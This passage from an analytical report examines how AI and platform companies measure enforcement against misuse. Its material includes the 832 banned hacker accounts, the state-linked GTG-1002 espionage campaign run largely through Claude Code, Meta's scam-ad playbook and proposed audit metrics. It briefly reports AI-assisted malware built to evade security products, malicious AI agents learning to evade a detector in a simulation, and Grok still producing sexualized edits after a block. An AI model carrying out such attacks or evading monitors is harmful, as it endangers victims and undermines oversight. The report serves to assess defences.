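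One person doing all this is striking, but unlike an uplift trial, the case has no comparison group, so Anthropic has to guess what the hacker would have managed without AI. People who achieve a lot with AI are also the people most likely to appear in a report on notable cases.

The two companies' claims are nevertheless compatible. OpenAI was asking whether criminals learned anything new from the models, while Anthropic was asking whether the models saved them labor. Anthropic found that none of its hacking cases depended on a kind of attack new to defenders, and that AI had mainly made familiar attacks less work. The models also improved between the two reports. Both companies have commercial reasons to play down how much their models help criminals, which reassures regulators, and to play it up, which advertises the product.

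If AI mostly saves criminals labor, a ban makes the crime more work but not impossible. It would then matter most for people who can't replace the lost help, such as a lone hacker without a second API key, and least for a state agency with hundreds of staff.

### The 832 banned hackers

A larger sample should be less skewed by the selection of striking stories. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used summaries of what the 832 accounts did between March 2025 and March 2026 to match their actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

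About two thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network. The typical account used 16 techniques in each half of the year.

Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed and how serious the actual or possible impact was. Guru and colleagues added these parts instead of multiplying them, so that a person who built working malware but had no known victim would still score well above zero. This is a sensible way to decide which accounts to investigate, but it means the score does not measure harm done. The researchers also say it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

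The rise in the share of accounts at medium risk or above, from a third to more than half, therefore shows that the accounts looked more worrying. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They point out that account discovery and automated data theft, which hackers normally do after breaking in, became more common, while phishing and the development of attack tools became less common. This is evidence that the banned hackers' activities changed, though the shift could also come from a change in which hackers Anthropic caught.

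Selection could also have raised the scores, because someone who directs a long attack through Claude probably leaves more detail to analyze than someone who asks for one script. If more such people were using Claude Code by the second half of the year, they would have made up more of the sample even if their share of all hackers hadn't grown.

The next comparison will be even harder because Anthropic is expanding its classifiers to detect techniques associated with high scores. If the classifiers work, the company will catch more high-scoring accounts next year, and their share will rise even if hackers behave as before. A random sample of all cyber-related bans would avoid some of this problem, but it would still miss hackers who escape detection.

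### The dispute over indicators

The most dangerous actor in the study, with the maximum score of 100, was a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that the group, which it suspected of working for a state, had used Claude Code to carry out much of an espionage campaign with little human direction. The group had broken into government and infrastructure targets in several countries.

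Some security researchers complained that Anthropic's report gave defenders nothing to act on. Threat reports usually list indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' internet addresses, web domains and digital fingerprints of their malware. Other organizations can search their own records for these to check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. The report included no such list, though the company said it had shared indicators privately.

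Private sharing reaches likely victims without telling the attackers which of their machines investigators have found. The group also relied on open-source security tools that honest testers use, so a list of those tools would have helped catch few spies. But private sharing leaves out every organization the company doesn't contact, and the public can't tell how much information was shared or whether it was useful. It also prevented outside experts from checking whether the campaign was as novel as Anthropic claimed, which mattered because the claim was good publicity for its model's power.

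Outside information has helped companies find abuse in several cases. OpenAI began investigating No Bell after a lead from Meta, and Anthropic found the radio operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner. OpenAI credited Anthropic's "timely and detailed" public reporting for the discovery that A2Z was linked to the operation Anthropic had banned.

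Anthropic's September 2026 report did include indicators for several of its hacking cases, among them attackers' internet addresses, domains and Telegram groups. It is unknown whether the earlier criticism prompted this. Such lists may lose their value quickly. In one case, Russian spies had AI agents test their malware against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected. A list of that malware's fingerprints could be out of date before a defender finished searching for them, but the description of how the group tricked people into handing over access to their email would remain useful for longer.

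## Internal documents and case histories: measures chosen for how they look

A company's published figures can't show why it chose one measure over another, but internal documents sometimes can. Those that Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 mainly showed how much Facebook missed. A later set, which Reuters began reporting on in November 2025, also shows Meta's staff discussing how their enforcement looked to regulators.

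The later documents span four years and come from several departments, including finance, legal and safety. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) reprints the main story, which Reuters published on December 31, 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes, which honored the series, reprint the earlier stories.

### The searches in Japan

In 2024, ads for obvious scams flooded Facebook and Instagram in Japan. Many offered fake investments or used AI to invent celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that the government would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. Regulators were judging the company by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. Meta's staff called these searches a "simple test" of how well the company tackled scams.

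Meta began an enforcement drive to reduce the number of scam ads, but staff also set out to do better on the test. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scam ads in the library, then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted apparently fraudulent ads from both the library and the platforms. They wrote of managing the "prevalence perception" of scams and making the ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

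Within a few months, staff reported finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none on the last four days of that week. A prominent legislator told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not impose the checks that Meta feared.

The deletions did some good because they removed real scam ads. But the regulators were using their searches as a sample of all ads, and Meta was deleting scam ads from that sample. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual searches find 500 of them. If the company deletes those 500, it removes 5% of the scam ads, but the regulators see a 100% drop. If it deletes 2,000 scam ads at random, it removes 20%, but the regulators still find about 400.

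Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that removing scam ads from the library was not misleading because this also removed them from the company's systems. He added that staff check the library because fewer scam ads there mean fewer on the platform. That would be true if the ads in the searches were typical of the rest, but they stop being typical when staff run the same searches to decide what to delete. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater".

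Meta then extended the method to other countries. Staff built keyword lists for each one, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for", and the tactic became part of a "general global playbook" that Meta used in markets including the United States, India and Brazil. Meta also changed the library to show only active ads by default, so scam ads it had already blocked no longer appeared in searches. It also made the system recheck every ad that came up in a new search, which removed some that had slipped past the filters. The rechecks help users too, but they also concentrate enforcement on the ads that outsiders look at.

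### The check that Meta put off

Meta was trying to avoid universal verification, an identity check on every advertiser. Without it, a fraudster can open an account with little more than an email address, a name and a birthdate, and can open another after a ban. Google began introducing universal verification in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers.

In November 2024, Meta's staff wrote that the checks were "commonly understood to be effective at reducing scam-risks". They also thought Meta could introduce them in less than six weeks in any country where it operates.

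The obstacle was cost. Staff estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion to put in place, and that blocking unverified advertisers could cost up to 4.8% of total revenue, or about $7.9 billion a year based on Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vets suspicious advertisers was told not to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

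The playbook set out how to delay the checks. A year before an expected rule, Meta should promise regulators a voluntary verification process and ask for time to let it work. Six months later, it should require checks of "new and risky" advertisers to gain more time. If the government made checks compulsory anyway, Meta should keep asking for an extension. Each step would give regulators a measure to cite, much as the defense contractors Krawiec describes adopted ethics codes to hold off federal rules. In Hong Kong, Meta staff helped regulators draft a voluntary anti-scam charter, and a lobbyist told colleagues that its final wording introduced no new commitments.

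Meta also considered verifying everyone voluntarily. Staff saw this as a chance to "set our own definitions of verification". They planned to announce it in the first half of 2025, but postponed the announcement and then canceled it. One of them wrote, without giving a reason, that the leadership had changed its mind. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation and said verification was "not a silver bullet".

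He has a point about verification. One internal analysis found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. By that figure, even blocking every unverified advertiser would leave about a third of the problematic advertising in place.

According to the papers, Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam ads. In a November 2024 document, staff calculated that the scam ads with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. According to the same document, Meta's leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone disputed that this was company policy.

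### Where governments required the checks

In 2023 Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. Regulators were not satisfied with Meta's response and extended the requirement to all advertisers. Meta staff wrote that each unverified scam ad would bring a $180,000 fine. They calculated that the fines would exceed everything Meta earned in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta verified its advertisers before the deadline.

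Breaches continued after that. Taipei Times (2025) reported that Meta was fined about $82,000 for failing to remove false ads within 24 hours of a notice. The city of Taipei had notified the company of 1,763 infractions in less than four weeks.

Estimates of what Taiwan's rules achieved differ widely. In Meta's tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it, including Singapore. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that stricter regulation had reduced investment scam ads by 96% and impersonation ads by 94% over a year. The ministry's *United Against Fraud* (2026) later reported even larger reductions and explained its counting method.

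| Estimate | What it counts | Comparison | Measures it reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: down by as much as 29% | Scam ads in places with compulsory checks | Before and immediately after the checks | Identity checks |
| Ministry, 2025: down 96% and 94% | Investment ads and impersonation ads | Over about a year | All of Taiwan's measures |
| Ministry, 2026: down 99% and 98% | The same two kinds, as detected by the ministry's scanner | Worst week of 2024 against an average week in June 2026 | All of Taiwan's measures |

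The ministry's figures cover other measures besides identity checks. Taiwan also scanned ads with its own AI system, set up a portal where citizens could report fraud, and required quick removal of fraudulent ads. The Ministry of Digital Affairs says platforms turn the fraud patterns it reports into training data and detection rules. Meta's figure covers only the immediate effect of one measure.

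The scanner found 77,484 high-risk investment ads in the worst week of 2024 and about 388 a week in June 2026. Comparing an average week with the worst one exaggerates the improvement, though the drop is too large for that to be the main explanation. Scammers may also have changed their ads so that the scanner no longer recognized them. It isn't clear whether the ministry calculated its 2025 figures the same way.

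The ministry counted the two kinds of ad that its rules had targeted first. Suppose 1,000 scam ads run each week, 200 of them about investments or impersonating someone. If those 200 fall to 10 and the other 800 fall to 700, the targeted kinds are down 95%, but scam ads overall are down only 29%. Both estimates could therefore be right.

### Ads sent somewhere else

Neither estimate includes the effects in other countries. Advertisers on Meta can target several countries at once. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often in the remaining countries. Staff wrote in March 2025 that the revenue had been "redistributed/rerouted" and that "this would go for harm as well". They concluded that unless Meta enforced verification everywhere, it would mostly be relocating the scams.

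The militants who switched from hijacking to kidnapping had to choose a new crime, but here Meta's software moved the ads to other countries without the scammer doing anything. If a scammer divides a budget equally among ten countries and one of them blocks the ads, the other nine each receive 11% more scam ads. The blocking country records complete success, but worldwide exposure to the scam stays about the same.

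Harm also moved to other channels within Taiwan. mashdigi's *Meta removed 780 million fraudulent ads in Taiwan!* reported Meta's warning in December 2025 that scammers were turning from ads to private messages. King of Computer Media's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026) cited police statistics showing a 733% rise in losses from scams that use online posts and single-page shopping sites.

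That rise is small compared with the fall in other fraud losses. The police figures compare July 2026 with August 2024, and total losses from telephone and online fraud fell by 71% between those months. Shopping scams account for about 9% of current losses, according to *數字會說話！「打詐有成」兩年財損狂降71% 一頁式購物暴增733%成新威脅* (魯闍, 2026). If total losses were 100 at the start, they are now 29, and shopping scams account for about 2.6 of that, up from 0.3. The increase offsets only about 3% of the fall in other losses.

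These statistics are the best evidence that Taiwan's measures helped people in Taiwan, because they count money that victims reported losing and don't depend on an ad scanner. Losses from fake investments fell by 89%. Identity checks don't explain the whole drop, since bank staff also began questioning customers about suspicious transfers and banks froze suspect accounts faster. Meta's platforms still featured in 84% of fraud cases from January to April 2026, by the Interior Ministry's count. Taiwan's statistics don't include victims in the countries that received the rerouted ads.

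### An effective team that Meta disbanded

Meta's Chinese business provides the opposite case, an effective measure that few outsiders knew about. Chinese companies spent more than $18 billion in 2024 on Meta ads aimed at people abroad, and Meta calculated that about 19% of the money came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special anti-fraud team cut that share to 9% in the second half of 2024.

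Staff then wrote that the team had been "asked to pause" after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Meta disbanded the team and let new Chinese ad agencies onto its platforms again. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%.

The share fell while the team was working and rose after it stopped, which is stronger evidence of an effect than a single before-and-after comparison. Other things changed at the same time, particularly the admission of new agencies, so the team may not account for the whole difference.

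The motive is less clear. Reuters could not find out exactly what Zuckerberg had said. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure and had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide. The motive is on record in a later case, from May 2025, when staff found 800 accounts that had generated $28 million in rule-breaking ads in a month, most of it through partners with special protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish those partners, another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Stone said the figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

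### Meta's figures in its defense

Stone's main evidence that Meta's work against scams had succeeded was that user reports of scams fell by 50% in a year. Reports could have fallen because there were fewer scams or because people had stopped reporting them. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. People who get no response have little reason to report again. If the share of victims who report scams dropped from 10% to 5%, reports would halve even if the number of scams stayed the same.

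A prevalence figure for scam ads would help settle the question. In December 2024, Meta's staff estimated internally that users saw ads with clear signs of fraud 15 billion times a day. Outsiders would have learned far more from that figure, published each year with a constant definition, than from the fall in complaints.

Some evidence of what Meta's systems missed comes from outsiders. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group whose reports get priority under EU law, flagged 26,255 Facebook pages that Meta then took down in 2025. SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026) gives the group's estimate that the pages had run about 5.9 million ads. Meta counted 159 million scam ads that year and says it found 92% of them before anyone reported them, which leaves about 12.7 million that someone reported first. If the two counts are comparable, one small group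 reported almost half of those. They may not be, because Debunk.org estimated its number from pages and Meta counted ads.

Meta later expanded verification. Meta (2026) said in March that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%, and that the rest would come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. Whether this closes the gap depends on whether the remaining advertisers are in fact low-risk. In 2024 Meta had estimated that 10.1% of its revenue came from scams and other banned ads, so in principle the unverified tenth could include all of them. Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" but declined to provide a better one. Meta has also said it sees signs that verification is working, but PPC Land's *Meta removes 134 million scam ads in 2025 amid expanding fraud crisis* noted that the company gave no specific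 metrics.

On December 3, 2026, the European Commission provisionally concluded that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission suggested advertiser verification as one remedy. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and can still contest them.

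The largest possible fine is 6% of worldwide annual revenue. That is about the same as staff's highest estimate of what universal verification would cost in its first year, including both the $2 billion and the lost revenue. But the lost revenue would recur every year, so a single fine might still be cheaper than verification.

### Testing a measure after the announcement

Outsiders can compare what a company announces with what its systems do, even without internal documents. In November 2025, Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz covertly tested Meta's ad screening. He wrote ads promising a weekly return of 10%, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. He then bought access to protected accounts through three resellers, at least two of them listed in Meta's directory of "trusted experts". Each charged him $30 or less to sign up, and he told all three that he intended to break Meta's rules.

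Meta's system began approving the ads within 20 minutes. They reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil and drew more than three dozen inquiries. Although the ads looked like a scam and Meta was using AI to detect scams, its AI advertising tool offered to improve them with ten new versions, one of which asked readers if they were "tired of living paycheck to paycheck".

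When Reuters presented its findings, Meta deleted the directory and said it was reviewing the program. The test showed where screening failed, though one set of ads can't give a detection rate. Human reviewers had to look at flagged ads from protected accounts before Meta removed them, and the ads kept running in the meantime. An early test that Horwitz ran without an agency suggested Meta often shut down flagged ads from ordinary accounts immediately. The ad system also blocked him from targeting Taiwan or Singapore, so the compulsory checks there were at least stopping unverified advertisers.

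The limits on Grok in January 2026 are a closer example of an AI company's enforcement. After X blocked sexualized edits in public posts, the chatbot itself still produced them in 82% of the Reuters reporters' attempts, and in 67% two weeks later. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the chatbot had not improved. Three rival chatbots had declined such requests, so xAI could probably have blocked them too.

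X applied the block to Grok's public posts, which were the only images outsiders could count, so the remaining misuse became harder to measure. This resembles the cleaned searches in Japan, but X also had a good reason to start with public posts, since publishing an image does more damage to the person in it. The tests can't show whether appearances or this harm mattered more to X.

### How far leaks and case histories can be trusted

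Someone chose which of Meta's documents to pass on, and Reuters chose which to quote. Stone said that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach". Some of them favor the company, such as plans to halve scam ads in certain markets and messages from managers congratulating staff on successful reductions. They also leave out important information, such as why the leadership canceled the verification announcement.

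A memo also records what its writer thought, which may not be why the company acted. A lobbyist who boasts of talking regulators out of a rule may be exaggerating to impress a manager, as OpenAI suspected the operators of Dark Clark had done. The evidence is stronger when several documents agree and fit the company's later actions. Meta's cost estimates, the playbook and the canceled announcement all suggest that the company knew the checks would help and delayed them partly to protect revenue.

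Leaks are also more likely at companies with unhappy employees, and they contain more when employees write things down. An AI company that settles its priorities in conversation, or tells staff to keep doubts about a filter out of their messages, leaves no written record to leak. The lack of similar documents from AI companies is therefore little evidence that they decide differently. Regulators can reduce this problem because they choose what to ask for. The Commission used Meta's replies to its information requests as well as complaints from users in several countries.

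Journalists investigate failures, and memos that record sound decisions rarely leak, so case histories can show that a company sometimes chooses measures for their appearance but not how often. To estimate that more fairly, researchers would need to list measures before anyone knew how they had turned out, such as every safeguard that the large AI companies announced in one year, and then run the same kind of test on each.

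Even complete records would seldom reveal a single motive. Meta bans an advertiser only when its system is at least 95% certain of fraud, a threshold that protects both honest businesses from mistaken bans and Meta's income. Advertisers who look suspicious but fall below it must pay more to win Meta's ad auctions. The surcharge prices some scammers out, while Meta earns more from those who stay. According to Stone, tests found that after Meta introduced the surcharge, scam reports fell and total ad revenue fell slightly. The staff who proposed it may have wanted both to reduce scams and to limit the loss of revenue, and the effect on users would have been the same whichever they cared about more.

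## Metrics that would tell the two apart

Outsiders can judge what a measure does without knowing why a company chose it, but they need better numbers than the total number of bans. The effect of account bans depends mainly on four numbers.

### A formula for misusers stopped

Let *N* be the number of serious misusers on a service, *d* the detection rate, *r* the return rate, and *w* the share of those who stay away but switch to an equally good tool. The number of serious misusers the company stops is

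*S* = *N* × *d* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *w*).

Take two invented measures, each facing 10,000 serious misusers. In both cases 60% of the people who don't come back switch to another tool.

| | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Serious misusers caught | 200 | 4,000 |
| Of these, return under a new account | 180 (90%) | 2,000 (50%) |
| Of the rest, switch to an equal tool | 12 | 1,200 |
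| Stopped | 8 | 800 |

A's ban total is 200 times B's, but B stops 100 times as many people as A. Detection accounts for a factor of 20 in that hundredfold difference, and the return rate accounts for a factor of 5. Switching doesn't affect the comparison because it is the same for both.

A would also gain most from better detection. Perfect detection would raise its result from 8 to 400, while ending returns would raise it only to 80 and ending switching only to 20. B is more balanced, and would reach 2,000 with perfect detection or no switching and 1,600 with no returns. Because the terms multiply, a company gains most by working on whichever factor is closest to zero.

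The formula assumes the company has one chance to catch each person. If returning users face the same detection rate every time, the share who eventually stay away is *d*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *dr*). That raises B's result to 1,000 and leaves A's at about 8.

The formula also ignores deterrence. Suppose B includes an identity check that discourages 4,000 of the 10,000 from trying. *N* falls to 6,000 and *S* falls from 800 to 480, as if the measure had become worse. But if 60% of the discouraged people use another tool, the check has stopped an additional 1,600. A fair comparison therefore needs an estimate of *N* from before the measure as well as after it. The formula also counts a ban on the first day the same as a ban after the money has gone. "Stopped" means only that someone has lost the tool, so the harm avoided still depends on uplift.

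### Counting serious misusers

A company could estimate *N* by drawing accounts at random and reviewing each one's history, much as Meta samples views to estimate prevalence. Sampling single chats would work less well, because a criminal can spread a job over many requests that each look harmless.

Serious misuse is rare, so a random sample of chats may contain none. If a share *p* of chats are violations, the chance that *n* random chats contain none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Finding no violations in 10,000 chats is therefore consistent with a rate of 0.03%, which would mean 30,000 violations a day on a service with 100 million daily chats.

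*Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses the same rule to decide when to stop collecting conversations. After 150 in a row with nothing new, fewer than 2% of future ones should contain anything new. *SignalCount* (2026), a paper on estimating counts in large collections of records, accepts a 10% chance of an empty sample, which lowers the upper limit to 2.3/*n*. In medicine, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned in 1983 that seeing no events does not make the risk zero, and later writers urged doctors to report an upper limit for complications that had not yet occurred. An AI company that has found no bioweapons plots could report an upper limit on their rate in the same way.

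The samples have to be large. If 10,000 of 100 million accounts belong to serious misusers, the company would need to review about 960,000 accounts to estimate their number to within a fifth. Software can help by picking out suspicious cases for closer study. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi and Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a system that has done this daily at Pinterest for more than a year.

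Sampling flagged and unflagged chats separately works well for estimating violations in the flagged chats, but poorly for the rest. Suppose a classifier flags 1 million of 100 million chats, and reviewers read 5,000 from each group. If they find 40 violations among the flagged chats, that group contains about 8,000. If they find none among the unflagged chats, that group could still contain up to 59,400, because the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.06% of 99 million. The estimate is least certain for the violations that the company's filters also miss.

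When a classifier labels the whole sample, the company has to correct for the classifier's mistakes. Let *c* be the share of violations it flags, *f* the share of harmless chats it flags, and *q* the share of all chats it flags. The true rate is then

*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*c* − *f*).

If a classifier flags 1.2% of chats, catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless chats, the true violation rate is about 0.25%, a fifth of the share flagged. If it wrongly flags 1.1% of harmless chats instead, the true rate is only 0.13%. Measuring this false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points would require people to check about 38,000 harmless chats by hand. For rarer violations, the corrected estimate is too imprecise to be useful unless the classifier wrongly flags almost no harmless chats.

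The chats are private, so only the company can draw these samples, though an outside auditor could choose the accounts and review them on the company's premises. A company could lower the figure by defining serious misuse narrowly or by sampling only the product that criminals use least.

### Planted accounts

The best way to estimate the detection rate is to create violations and see how many the company catches. Airports do this with planted threat images. An auditor of an AI company might open 100 accounts, use each for a scripted job such as a phishing campaign against a firm the auditor set up, and count the bans after 30 days.

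If the company catches 30 of the 100 accounts, the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 22% to 40%. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial filter for harmful text, also uses Wilson intervals because the usual approximation is unreliable in samples of this size. Narrowing the range to three points either way would take about 900 accounts. A hundred are enough to distinguish measure B from measure A, but not to show that a filter improved by five points since last year.

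The planted accounts must also do something harmful enough to deserve a ban. *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024) used automated accounts to post the word "test" or a harmless picture on several social networks, which tests whether platforms stop bots, not whether they stop scams. Facebook suspended the researchers three times, but their fourth attempt got through. Since *N* counts people rather than accounts, Facebook caught none under this measure, even though it caught three of the four accounts.

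A platform can also ban a planted account for something other than misuse. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that TikTok banned 5 of the study's automated accounts toward the end of the study and 15 more afterward. In Italy, it banned them so fast that the audit could not run. A likely cause was that some connections did not come from the country the researchers had intended. An auditor can allow for this by planting a second group of accounts with the same setup and innocent behavior. If the company bans 30 of 100 misusers and 20 of 100 innocent accounts, its system is responding mostly to the setup.

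Auditors can also buy fake engagement from professionals, who build their accounts to escape detection. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (*Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2026), working for a NATO-accredited research center, bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers for 126 of their own posts in late 2025. They identified 30,011 accounts that delivered the engagement and checked them again five weeks later. Platforms had removed 50.4% on average, with each of the seven platforms weighted equally, compared with 13% in 2024. Removal rates ranged from 4% on TikTok to 96% on the Russian network VKontakte. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) reported that platforms had acted on 19.7% of the fraudulent accounts its researchers identified.

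Outsiders can measure enforcement on social media because accounts post in public. Some AI output is also public, such as the images Grok posted on X, and researchers could study it in the same way. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) collected tweets about ten minutes after they were posted in September 2022, then checked five months later which ones were gone. For private chats, auditors have to set up their own test accounts.

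Companies can run an easier test by replaying old cases. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) describes a security company that tested a new model on 28 known cases of customers abusing its product. The model caught 35 percentage points more of them than the old rules did, but the uncertainty interval ran from 15 to 56 points. A bigger problem is that a replay leaves out abuse the company has never noticed.

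A detection rate also goes out of date. In a simulated social network in *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025), the system at first caught about 90% of the malicious AI agents, but the rate fell to about 75% when the survivors could study what the banned agents had posted. The trial had only ten malicious agents, but real criminals also adapt, so auditors would need to repeat their tests with new scripts.

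The easiest way for a company to cheat is to find the planted accounts. TikTok removed the fake activity from posts that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported to it, while similar activity stayed on posts they had not reported. An auditor should therefore keep most of the planted accounts secret until the end of the audit. A company could also suspend every new account that resembles the auditor's, including those of honest newcomers, which is another reason to plant innocent accounts.

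It is less clear who may do the planting. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), which tested commercial filters, pointed out that nobody had publicly evaluated the in-house monitors of companies such as Anthropic. Academics who try may run into anti-fraud laws. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that researchers often hide that their accounts are fake, because the platform might otherwise treat them differently.

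Regulators are in a stronger position to test enforcement, and some already run such tests on other services. According to its *Transparency notice*, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has researchers use its own accounts to place and report advertisements. It also hired an agency to set up accounts for fictional children on app stores. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, told the gaming platform Roblox that it would directly test whether nine promised safety measures work (*Roblox on notice over ongoing concerns about online child grooming*).

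### Returning users

Counting repeat bans gives only a minimum for the return rate, but a company can raise that minimum by matching new accounts to banned ones. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022) studied 8,551 pairs of banned and replacement accounts on Wikipedia. The replacements resembled the originals in username, choice of pages and writing style, and a classifier almost always ranked a new account's true predecessor at or near the top. But the study covered evaders who had already been identified, and they are probably the easiest to match.

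A company can estimate how many banned users return undetected by comparing the results of two independent detection methods. Suppose it bans 1,000 people. Matching payment details finds that 300 of them came back, matching writing style finds 200, and 100 people are on both lists. The second method found a third of the people on the first list. If it found a third of everyone who came back, then 600 people returned and the company missed 200 of them. The real number is higher if careless people are easy to spot by both methods.

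A company that doesn't look for returning users will report a return rate of zero. An auditor can test for this by opening a new account each time the company bans one of the auditor's planted accounts. If the company recognizes only a quarter of these replacement accounts, its published return rate is probably about a quarter of the true one.

### The price of a replacement account

Market prices are a check that the company doesn't control. Most online services send a text message to confirm a new user's phone number, and vendors with farms of SIM cards sell these confirmations in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the price of a confirmation daily for more than 500 services in 197 countries. The index's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among these services.

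If a company makes it harder to open accounts, the price of fake accounts should rise, but this deters fraudsters only when the price approaches what an account earns them. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. The researchers attribute the high prices to SIM costs and photo ID rules, which individual platforms don't set.

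Demand also affects prices. In the month before national elections, confirmations cost 12% more on Telegram and 15% more on WhatsApp, probably because people running influence campaigns were buying. Vendors also vary in reliability. When the researchers tried to confirm fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If a confirmation costs 8 cents and works 21% of the time, each successful one costs 38 cents. To isolate a company's own effort, an analyst would compare the price of confirming an account on its service with the prices for other services in the same country and week, and adjust for failures.

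Figures from Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues suggest that price and removal measure different things, although the researchers interpret high prices partly as a sign that a platform works harder to block fake accounts.

| Platform | Price of a fake account, 2025 (euro cents) | Fake accounts removed after five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% |
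| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% |

X removed more than four fifths of the fake accounts, but a new one cost little more than a cent, so sellers can replace whatever X removes. TikTok's fake accounts cost over five times as much, but almost all of them survived. A company needs to do well on both removal and price, since a high price does little if the account then lasts for months.

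Access to AI models is also resold, but the resale prices are hard to interpret as a measure of enforcement. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, found resellers offering Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China, for as little as 10% of the official price. They can replace a banned account within hours. *Free tokens for sale*, by the login security company Okta, describes a service charging 5% to 15% of the official price. These low prices don't show that identity checks and bans cost resellers nothing, because they partly reflect free trial credits and possibly the sale of customers' chats, and some resellers secretly substitute a cheaper model. Qian cites an audit in which a supposed Gemini model scored 37% on a medical test that the real one passed with 84%. Most customers are also ordinary developers, not serious misusers.

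A sudden change in price is more informative than the price itself. *The Game is Over* (www1.ru, May 2026) reported that resale prices for ChatGPT subscriptions in Russia had risen several-fold in a few weeks, after OpenAI began detecting suspicious sessions more often. If this is right, the crackdown made returning more expensive, but the report relies on a single Telegram channel.

### People who switch to another tool

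No single company can measure switching between providers. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) says that the groups in one OpenAI report typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out their schemes with other models.

Joint tracking could measure how many banned users switch to another company. After each ban, companies could send scrambled versions of the account's email address, phone number and payment card to a neutral body, which would count how many reappear at another company within three months. The body would also need to know who already had an account elsewhere, to avoid counting them as switching. A thousand banned users would be enough to measure a 60% switching rate to within about three percentage points. The count would be a minimum because it would miss people who change all their details or run an open-weight model on their own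 machines.

People who move to a second AI tool also don't necessarily do as much harm there. In June 2020 Reddit closed thousands of forums for hateful content but did not ban their members. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, used data on nearly every comment on the site and found that the most active members moved to other forums and commented more than before, but their comments there were no more toxic. An AI study would need data on what people do with the second tool, which only its maker can see.

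Companies could exaggerate switching to excuse weak enforcement, or play it down to make their bans look useful. The neutral body should therefore publish the figure. It should also return only totals, because if companies copied one another's ban lists, one company's mistake could get an innocent person banned from every major model.

### Harm before the ban, and harm from it

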